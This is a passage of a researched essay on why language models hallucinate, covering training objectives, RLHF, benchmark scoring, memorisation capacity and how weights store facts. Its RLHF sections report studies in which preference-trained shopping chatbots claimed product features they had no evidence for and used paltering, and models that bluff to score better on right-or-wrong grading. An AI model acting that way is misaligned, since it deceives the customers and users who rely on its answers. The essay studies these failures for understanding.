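Kalai and colleagues put more weight on the nature of the facts themselves. Base models rarely misspell words or forget to close a bracket, although nobody labelled such errors in the training text. Models learn spelling and birthdays under the same objective, so the objective can't by itself explain why they get one right and the other wrong. Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns. They compare this to an algorithm that learns to label photographs of pets. It can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if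 the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however advanced it is, even though every label is true and it is trained only to give the right answer.

The comparison explains why a system lacks an answer, but not why it gives one anyway. If developers let the pet algorithm answer "unknown" and penalised it for wrong dates, it would soon stop guessing. A base model can write "I don't know" too, but cross-entropy rewards it for matching how often writers say so in the same context. Writers say it when they don't know something, which has little to do with what the model's weights contain. An obituary writer almost always knows the date of birth, so the objective trains a model that continues an obituary to supply a specific date, even if it hasn't learned the right one.

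The theorems are less useful for deciding whether models are sensitive to truth, because they define truth in terms of text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth". In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. If the source sometimes named Sydney as Australia's capital, that would count as a fact. Kalai and Vempala avoid this absurdity by assuming that the source is always right, but that makes plausible text and true text the same by definition, so the theorem can't be used to determine which one a model follows when they differ.

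Das and Srivastava also extend the theorem. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. Hallucination requires innovation, since every training statement is true by assumption. They prove that the reverse also holds with high probability, so a model that gives up calibration would likely still hallucinate unless it stopped producing new statements. Under the basic assumptions, the 2023 bound weakened as the training set grew and eventually ruled nothing out, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken as the training set grows.

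The extended theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but plainly false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce endless new statements and get them right. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases, and say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them. The theorem therefore applies to arbitrary facts, and doesn't show that LLMs can't generalise.

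### Hallucinations as guesses

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes calling these errors guesses. He compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes "Thomas Edison", because a small chance of a mark is better than none. Embarrassment keeps most students from inventing a whole essay on the same principle, but it doesn't stop a model. He thinks anyone would do the same under the same incentives, and so rejects the argument that hallucinations are so bizarre that LLMs must be blind pattern-matchers.

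"Guess" is a better word than "hallucination" for a made-up birthday. A calibrated model that gives each date a probability of about 1/365 accurately represents its uncertainty. The answer appears falsely certain when the software samples one date and prints it without the probability. "Guess" fits less well when the training text is wrong, as with Sydney, or when a model treats a false claim as true for lack of memory.

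Cross-entropy loss punishes wrong guesses, because any probability a model gives to a wrong token is probability it can't give to the right one. Alexander is therefore wrong to write that in training "guessing correctly is rewarded, guessing incorrectly isn't punished". Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday. Spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates gives an expected loss of 8.5 bits, while putting 0.99 on one date and spreading the rest over the others gives 15.1 bits. Pretraining thus discourages confident guessing quite strongly. The task is more like weather forecasting than a school exam, because the model must put a probability on every possible answer and can't leave the question blank.

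He also writes that a model starts out hallucinating 100% of the time and that post-training brings the figure down. But Kalai and colleagues note that LLMs seldom make errors about facts as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday, so the 100% figure can be right only if "hallucinating" includes giving true answers. The word would then no longer imply that an answer is false. His exam comparison works much better for later training and testing, because Kalai and colleagues argue that graders at those stages often give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero.

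## What later training rewards

During pretraining, nobody scores the model's own statements, so a made-up birthday is never marked wrong. In most post-training, the model writes answers and developers have them scored. A false answer can then get a lower score because it is false, depending on who or what does the scoring.

Post-training usually begins with example answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model learns to write what a good assistant would plausibly write. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, each answer the model produces receives a numerical reward, and the weights are adjusted to make well-rewarded answers more likely. After this, "optimised for plausibility" no longer describes the model. An assistant that writes "I don't know" where an obituary would give a date of birth matches its training text less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy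 incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in their theorem's sense.

### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They can't judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

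P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. The reward model is also trained with cross-entropy loss, applied to raters' choices instead of tokens, and this loss has no term for truth either.

Truth can still affect the scores through the raters. Suppose they prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" unless they catch a falsehood in it. If they catch 20% of falsehoods, a confident falsehood wins 80% of its comparisons with "I don't know", and the reward model learns to score it about 1.4 points higher. If they catch half, the two answers score the same. If they catch 80%, the falsehood scores about 1.4 points lower. So raters with the same preferences can train a model to bluff or to admit ignorance,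 depending on how much they check.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the person asking can check very little. Its Marketplace dataset has 1,200 scenarios in which a shop's chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the chatbot also has a list of features. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the experimenters varied the chatbot's information about that feature in the cheapest product. "Yes" is always the most pleasing answer, because it means the customer can have what she wants at the lowest price.

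They compared two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions given extra RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. Another LLM classified what each reply claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

| What the chatbot's list said | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
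| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The satisfaction ratings also went up, and more than 80% of replies got the top mark. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before the extra training, Llama-2-7b replied that two of the sets had no panel type listed and that the third was an LED model. Afterwards, it suggested that the two sets with no panel type listed might have deeper blacks and more vivid colours.

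The Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims depend on its internal beliefs. Liang and colleagues estimate the belief, p, by putting a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives to "true". The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it tells her that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r<sub>pb</sub>|, where r<sub>pb</sub> = √(q(1 − q)) × (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)/σ

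Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true". If q is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, average beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3 give a correlation of 0.83 and an index of 0.17, while averages of 0.6 and 0.5 give an index of 0.83. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have a correlation near −1 and an index near 0, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, keep track of the truth.

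After the preference training, the index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues also report that the model's information about the products had not become much less reliable, but what it told the customer had mostly stopped depending on that information. This weakens the argument that LLMs are indifferent to truth simply because they predict words, because the same network, with the same architecture and pretraining, became much more indifferent when developers changed the reward.

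The index has weaknesses. A perfectly sincere model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5, would have a correlation of 0.87 and so an index of 0.13 rather than 0. A more serious problem affects the scores for OpenAI's models on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, but these high scores are weak evidence against the models because the analysis kept only scenarios in which the assistant had unfavourable information about what it was selling. An honest assistant would make much the same admission every time, and a correlation can't reveal a connection when one of the two variables hardly varies. The 0.285 rise on Marketplace is much better evidence, since the truth varied there.

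Liang and colleagues also used an LLM judge to look for misleading language, including "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. An investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but leaving out its high risk. Paltering increased more than any other form of misleading language after RLHF, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. These counts are less reliable than the table of claims because people often disagreed about whether a reply was misleading. But even a perfect fact-checker would miss paltering if it only marked each sentence true or false, because each sentence is true.

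The experiment shows that preference training can do this, but not that it usually does. The models are small and old, and developers of commercial assistants would presumably reward more than a shopper's immediate satisfaction.

### Whether preferences carry any signal of truth

*The Polite Liar* argues much more broadly that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so that in the resulting rewards "truth carries no gradient", meaning that they don't push the model's weights towards truth. One of its examples is a commercial chatbot that gave the time in Tokyo to the minute and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

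The claim implies that a true answer and an equally polished false one earn the same reward on average, as they would if raters never noticed errors or never minded them. The paper's evidence doesn't show this. The paper reports that raters "often" choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one full of hedges, but those answers differ in confidence as well as accuracy. It also cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies, but nobody had separately assessed the replies' accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the preferred replies were.

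However, Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that RLHF and related methods reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. An ordinary rater has a fair chance of recognising these errors, but she would almost never spot a wrong birthday for an obscure computer scientist without looking it up.

In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator who rates a shopping assistant has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The *Machine Bullshit* project page describes a method called hindsight simulation, which simulates the later consequences of the conversation before anyone gives feedback. Liang and colleagues, who also created the Bullshit Index, report that this drastically reduced misalignment. The result suggests that the shopping assistant's problems came largely from rewarding its answers before the outcome of the purchase was known, though the experiment didn't directly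 test whether raters punish factual errors.

*The Polite Liar* itself recommends training raters to penalise unjustified assertions, which could work only if raters' preferences can reflect whether an assertion is true. The paper could more defensibly claim that preferences reflect truth only weakly where checking is slow or raters lack expertise. Users most need the model's help in these cases, so the weaker claim is still a serious criticism.

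### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns zero.

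Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an LLM marks replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even its marking instructions may favour bluffing, because a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

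OpenAI's post on hallucination compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the comparison shows what accuracy scores leave out.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first and gpt-5-thinking-mini second. But when o4-mini gives an answer, it is right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

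According to the same post, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that they contribute through selection, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures, training methods and which model to release. A technique that makes a model more cautious tends to lower its accuracy, so a team that wants a high score has a reason to leave it out. This is plausible, and OpenAI is well placed to know, but it is an argument about what developers will do. Showing how much hallucination the scoring causes would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules.

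### Grading with penalties

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. They choose a confidence threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model answers with probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and one with 90% confidence scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

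| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

India's JEE entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". Without a stated rule, no benchmark can rank a cautious model and a bold one fairly, because each suits some purposes. Stating the rule also lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when someone asks how many people a lift can carry.

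The 2026 paper tested this on four models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers under a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. At first the prompts didn't mention the scoring.

| Average score | Accuracy, ordinary answer | Accuracy, with safeguard | 1 point off per error, ordinary answer | 1 point off per error, with safeguard |
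|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered the models' accuracy but improved their other scores. When Kalai and colleagues stated the one-point penalty in the question, scores without the safeguard also rose, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. This suggests the models could adjust their caution to the stakes, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

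The safeguard also did better under an open rubric with no penalty, but that result is less impressive because the instructions then told the model never to abstain. This turned the safeguard into a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The experiment involved no training, but it shows which scoring rules would let a cautious system score well, which one would need to know before training such a system.

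### Rewarding checked answers

For some tasks, developers can replace both raters and reward models with a program that runs code against tests, compares a number with the known answer, or verifies a formal proof. This comes closest to rewarding truth, because a wrong proof gets no reward even if it is fluent and a reader would have liked it.

The method works best when the answer follows from the question. *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, Storchan's commentary in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, argues that it helps with arithmetic, logic and code but not with arbitrary facts. A model can count the letters in a word by spelling it out, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. Storchan may understate the benefit a little, since *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it already holds, but reasoning can't retrieve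 facts the model never learned.

Storchan illustrates the difference with scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5 scored 41.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, the score fell from 51% for GPT-5 to 39% for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 recovered only to 45%. He interprets this as a trade of memory for ability on harder tasks, which makes sense for products that can search the web. The scores don't establish the cause, because the models differ in more than their rewards, and a model that declines more questions may also score lower. Still, they show that models can improve on checkable tasks without recalling more facts.

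A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing, as benchmarks do, but more directly, because it changes the model's weights, while a benchmark affects the model through its developers' decisions. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, training will make guesses more likely and "I don't know" less likely. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search fails to find a clear answer.

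Developers can use the penalty rule as a reward instead, or they can score the model's stated confidence. The Brier score, long used in weather forecasting, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible. Under this rule alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Adding a point for each right answer fixes that. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right then earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p<sup>2</sup>, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

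The quality of any such reward depends on the checker. Kalai and colleagues note that LLMs grading mathematics sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Training with such a grader rewards a model for convincing answers, even wrong ones. Training on human preferences has the same weakness.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on new but correct information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. One possible explanation is that training a model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't yet learned may also teach it to guess on other questions.

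### Training for abstention

OpenAI's models have varied widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, attempted nearly every question, and the still later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half. Reasoning ability evidently doesn't determine how cautious a model will be, and developers' other choices seem to matter a good deal.

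Caution is useful only if a model declines questions it would probably get wrong. A rerun of the OpenAI comparison in the 2026 paper suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly does. When asked in the ordinary way, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined 1.5%. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred, which added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones. Its success rate on those extra questions was around 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer before.

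That trade-off looks worthwhile. When instructed to give its best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to guess, not from holding fewer facts. The two models differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any particular training method.

*The Polite Liar* reports that training which explicitly rewards "I don't know" makes models more truthful, but people find them less helpful. If developers then apply ordinary preference training, raters' preferences may undo some of the gain in truthfulness.

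In their published documents, developers have begun to treat a wrong answer as worse than none. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. According to Kalai and colleagues, the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. This is an improvement on accuracy alone, but it sets the same threshold for a question about a made-up acronym as for one about the load limit of a lift. Users rarely state a threshold, so the developer has to choose one for most conversations.

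## Whether the weights store text and facts or abstract from them

A model's weights might hold passages of the training text, facts stored separately from the sentences that stated them, or general patterns that also apply to new text. Researchers have found evidence of each and have begun to measure how much the weights can hold.

### Telling memorisation from generalisation

A model that completes a sentence correctly may have memorized the sentence or worked out the ending. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model that produces the number might remember the text or might be able to multiply, and the output looks the same either way.

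They separate the two by compression, measured in the same bits as cross-entropy. A model that has seen a text before can usually encode it in fewer bits. Morris and colleagues compare the model they are studying with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text, which stands in for the general patterns of the language. The unintended memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = log<sub>2</sub> max{p̂(x), p<sub>ref</sub>(x)} − log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>ref</sub>(x)

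where p̂ is the model's probability for x and p<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 120 with the model under study, the model has memorised 80 bits of it. If the reference model can also work out 2<sup>100</sup>, then getting the number right counts as generalisation.

Under this definition, a model can hold many facts and still have a low memorisation score. If a small model predicts Canberra as the capital of Australia, it has "generalised", because a reference model trained on a large part of the web predicts the same. A low score means only that the model holds little that a good general model wouldn't also predict.

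### How much fits

To find how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which share no patterns, so anything a model learned about them was memorisation. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the training set grew, models memorised more until they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stopped at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

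These models had between about 100,000 and 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but for a separate experiment on whether one can tell that a text was in the training set. Applying the 3.6 figure to a commercial model is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the results were regular.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. One recent model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at only about 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and looks too low for uncompressed text. Even 7 terabytes is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity, so the model can't contain a copy of all its training text.

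Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model stores, rather than how many strings. They generated biographies of invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, who was born on 2 October 1996 and worked for Meta. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work, in sentences with varied wording. They then calculated the minimum number of bits the model needed to store to have learned these details as accurately as it did.

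There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, so storing one takes about 16 bits. The other details take about seven or eight bits each, except for the city of work, which is always where the employer has its headquarters. A model that learns the headquarters of all 263 employers needs no extra bits to store each person's city of work, so even a pure test of stored facts leaves some room for abstraction.

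Models of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of roughly 3.7 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This conclusion is less certain than the measurement because it depends on their belief that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

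Real training text also contains much that isn't worth remembering. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li recovered most of the loss by putting the same marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. Without any instruction about the marker, the model learned to favour the marked text because it contained the reusable information.

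A third estimate is much lower, at 0.785 bits per weight. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this in small networks trained to produce a random label when given four random tokens.

| What the model had to store | Conditions | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | A million training steps | About 3.6 |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
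| Invented biographies | 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| Random labels | Strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

The measurements differ partly because they count different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each detail to a name, but only the details and names count towards its score. Song and Ye's networks had only roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Song and Ye also trained them with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. Engineers use both to discourage memorisation, so these methods probably explain much of the gap, although Song and Ye didn't test this. They describe their figure as what the networks achieved, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

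### From memorising to generalising

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on real web text, after removing all duplicate passages. Memorisation rose with the amount of text until the text exceeded the model's capacity. It then fell, and the model began to predict unseen text better. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces general patterns. But part of the fall comes from how they measure memorisation. They count it only where the model predicts the text better than a larger reference model does, and a small model trained on a lot of varied text will seldom do so.

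Their test of extraction doesn't have this problem. They gave models the beginnings of passages and checked whether the models could finish them word for word. With enough training text, the models finished passages from the training set about as often as passages they had never seen, so the correct endings must mostly have been predictable.

A few passages stayed memorised, typically those with the rarest words. A model with 20 million weights, trained mainly on English, could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from its first token. This is compatible with the evidence that models lose rare facts, because a model of English predicts Japanese text very poorly, and storing the passage therefore lowers the loss a good deal. An obscure person's birthday appears in an ordinary English sentence, so learning it lowers the loss by only about 8.5 bits.

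Models can learn general patterns before they run out of capacity to memorise. Song and Ye trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. (If they wrap at 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which leaves 3.) They used half of the possible problems for training and the other half to test whether the networks had learned the rule. Some networks had plenty of capacity to memorise every answer they were shown, but learned the rule straight away.

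Song and Ye explain this by speed. They measured how long each network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Smaller networks took less time to learn the rule than to memorise the data. In larger networks memorising was quicker, so they tended to memorise the answers first and discover the rule later, a delay known as grokking. The network size at which the two times were equal was strongly correlated with the size at which grokking began, but overestimated it by about 48%. The experiments used toy problems with a single exact rule, and nobody has shown that the relative speed of learning and memorising also determines what an LLM does with ordinary prose.

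### Whole books in the weights

A model can't hold all its training text, but it could still hold a large amount of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights has room for 31.5 gigabytes. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so more than 100,000 books of that length would fit even without compression.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test until they reached the end of the book, which took about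 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models almost never assign such high probabilities to the next 50 tokens of a novel unless they have memorised them. An early Llama model from Meta gave one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of about 35%, so it would produce the exact words about once in every three attempts.

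Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Cooper and colleagues gave it only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it produced an almost perfect copy of the entire book. They didn't use random sampling, so the result didn't depend on chance.

Earlier studies mostly reported averages over passages drawn at random from the training data, and averages hide such cases. If a model had memorised one book in 200 completely and nothing of the others, its average would be 0.5%, which describes none of the books. For the same reason, these results don't contradict those of Morris and colleagues, who removed duplicates and were interested in typical passages. The model may have memorised *Harry Potter* because, unlike a typical passage, it is quoted all over the web,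 although Cooper and colleagues say the reasons for memorisation are not fully understood.

The method looks for exact wording, so it would miss a close paraphrase. Another limit is that it applies to models that simply continue text. A chatbot built on the same weights might refuse to recite a novel, even though the novel would still be in the weights.

### How the weights hold facts

A model can memorise a passage that contains a fact without being able to use the fact in any other way. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), an earlier part of the series on invented biographies, shows how large the difference between memorising a fact and using it can be. Models first learned everyone's biography, then learned to answer questions about some of the people. The test was whether they could answer the same questions about the others.

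The models answered over 96.6% of the test questions correctly when each biography had appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, but only 9.7% when each had appeared in a single wording. In one sense the models trained on single wordings had the information, since they had learned text that contained it, but they apparently hadn't connected it to the person's name in a way that let them answer questions about it. Mixing questions into the training from the beginning raised accuracy for single wordings to over 85%. *Physics of Language Models* compares this to studying to pass a test and doubts that it is practical.

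The result supports a distinction between storing text and storing facts. It also gives another reason why LLMs do well on capital cities, which people mention in many different sentences, and badly on people whose details appear in one short profile. The models were small and trained on artificial data, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial systems.

Other researchers have looked for the place where facts sit. LLMs consist of a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can write the feed-forward part as

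FF(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> f(x · k<sub>i</sub>) v<sub>i</sub>

where x represents the text so far, as seen from one position. Each key k<sub>i</sub> responds to a certain pattern in x, and the function f turns the match into a strength. The layer then adds up the values v<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by its strength, and a value can make particular next tokens more likely. Geva and colleagues found keys in the lower layers that responded to surface patterns, such as a particular final word, and keys in the upper layers that responded more to topics. But a layer's output usually combined many values, so this isn't a filing cabinet with one fact per drawer.

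The edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome treats one feed-forward matrix W as such a memory. The editor finds the key k* that the network computes for "Eiffel Tower" and a value v* that leads it to write "Rome", then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)u<sup>T</sup>

The vector u satisfies u<sup>T</sup>k* = 1, so W′k* equals v*. It is also chosen to have small dot products with other common keys, so that other facts change as little as possible.

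In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that knowing which layer appeared to store a fact was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, so successful edits do not confirm, as they had seemed to, that researchers had found that place. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the new one, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

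Allen-Zhu and Li found that, with 1,000 exposures per fact, even models with no feed-forward layers held close to 2 bits per weight. A network can therefore store facts outside its feed-forward layers, although those layers can also act as memories and the formula remains a useful description of them. The editing experiments show that a small change to the weights can change one answer, but not that the model held that fact as a separate record.

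The "reversal curse" is evidence that the weights don't store each fact as a separate record. In a 2023 paper of that name, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The result was similar for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

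A database with one row for Cruise and his mother could identify either person from the other. A language model can fail to do this because of next-token training. Training on a sentence that begins with Hawthorne rewards the model for predicting the composition from the name, but never the name from the composition. The weights therefore store the sentence in a form flexible enough for the model to answer a question about it, but not flexible enough to recall the fact in both directions.

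The curse applies to recall, not to reasoning in general. A model can easily answer in either direction when the sentence about Hawthorne is in its input. Later researchers reduced the effect substantially by training models on text in both normal and reverse order. GPT-4's scores are now old, and a current model may do better on famous families, if only because more of its training text states the relationship in both directions. There is still no reason to expect a model to recall a fact in the reverse direction without such text or special training.

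### Tests with invented languages

None of this shows whether a model can apply what it has learned to something new. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models to write in invented languages, given only a description of the rules and no example answers. Correct answers had to look very unlike ordinary text, so a model that relied on which symbols usually occur together should have got them wrong.

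The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3-32B, both with and without its step-by-step reasoning. Each of these five set-ups attempted each task 50 times.

One group of tasks tested whether models merely repeat odd material from the prompt. In the first version, the task was to write an ordinary English story. In the second, the task was the same, but the prompt included a list of rare letter pairs. In the third, the prompt described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the task was to write a story in that language.

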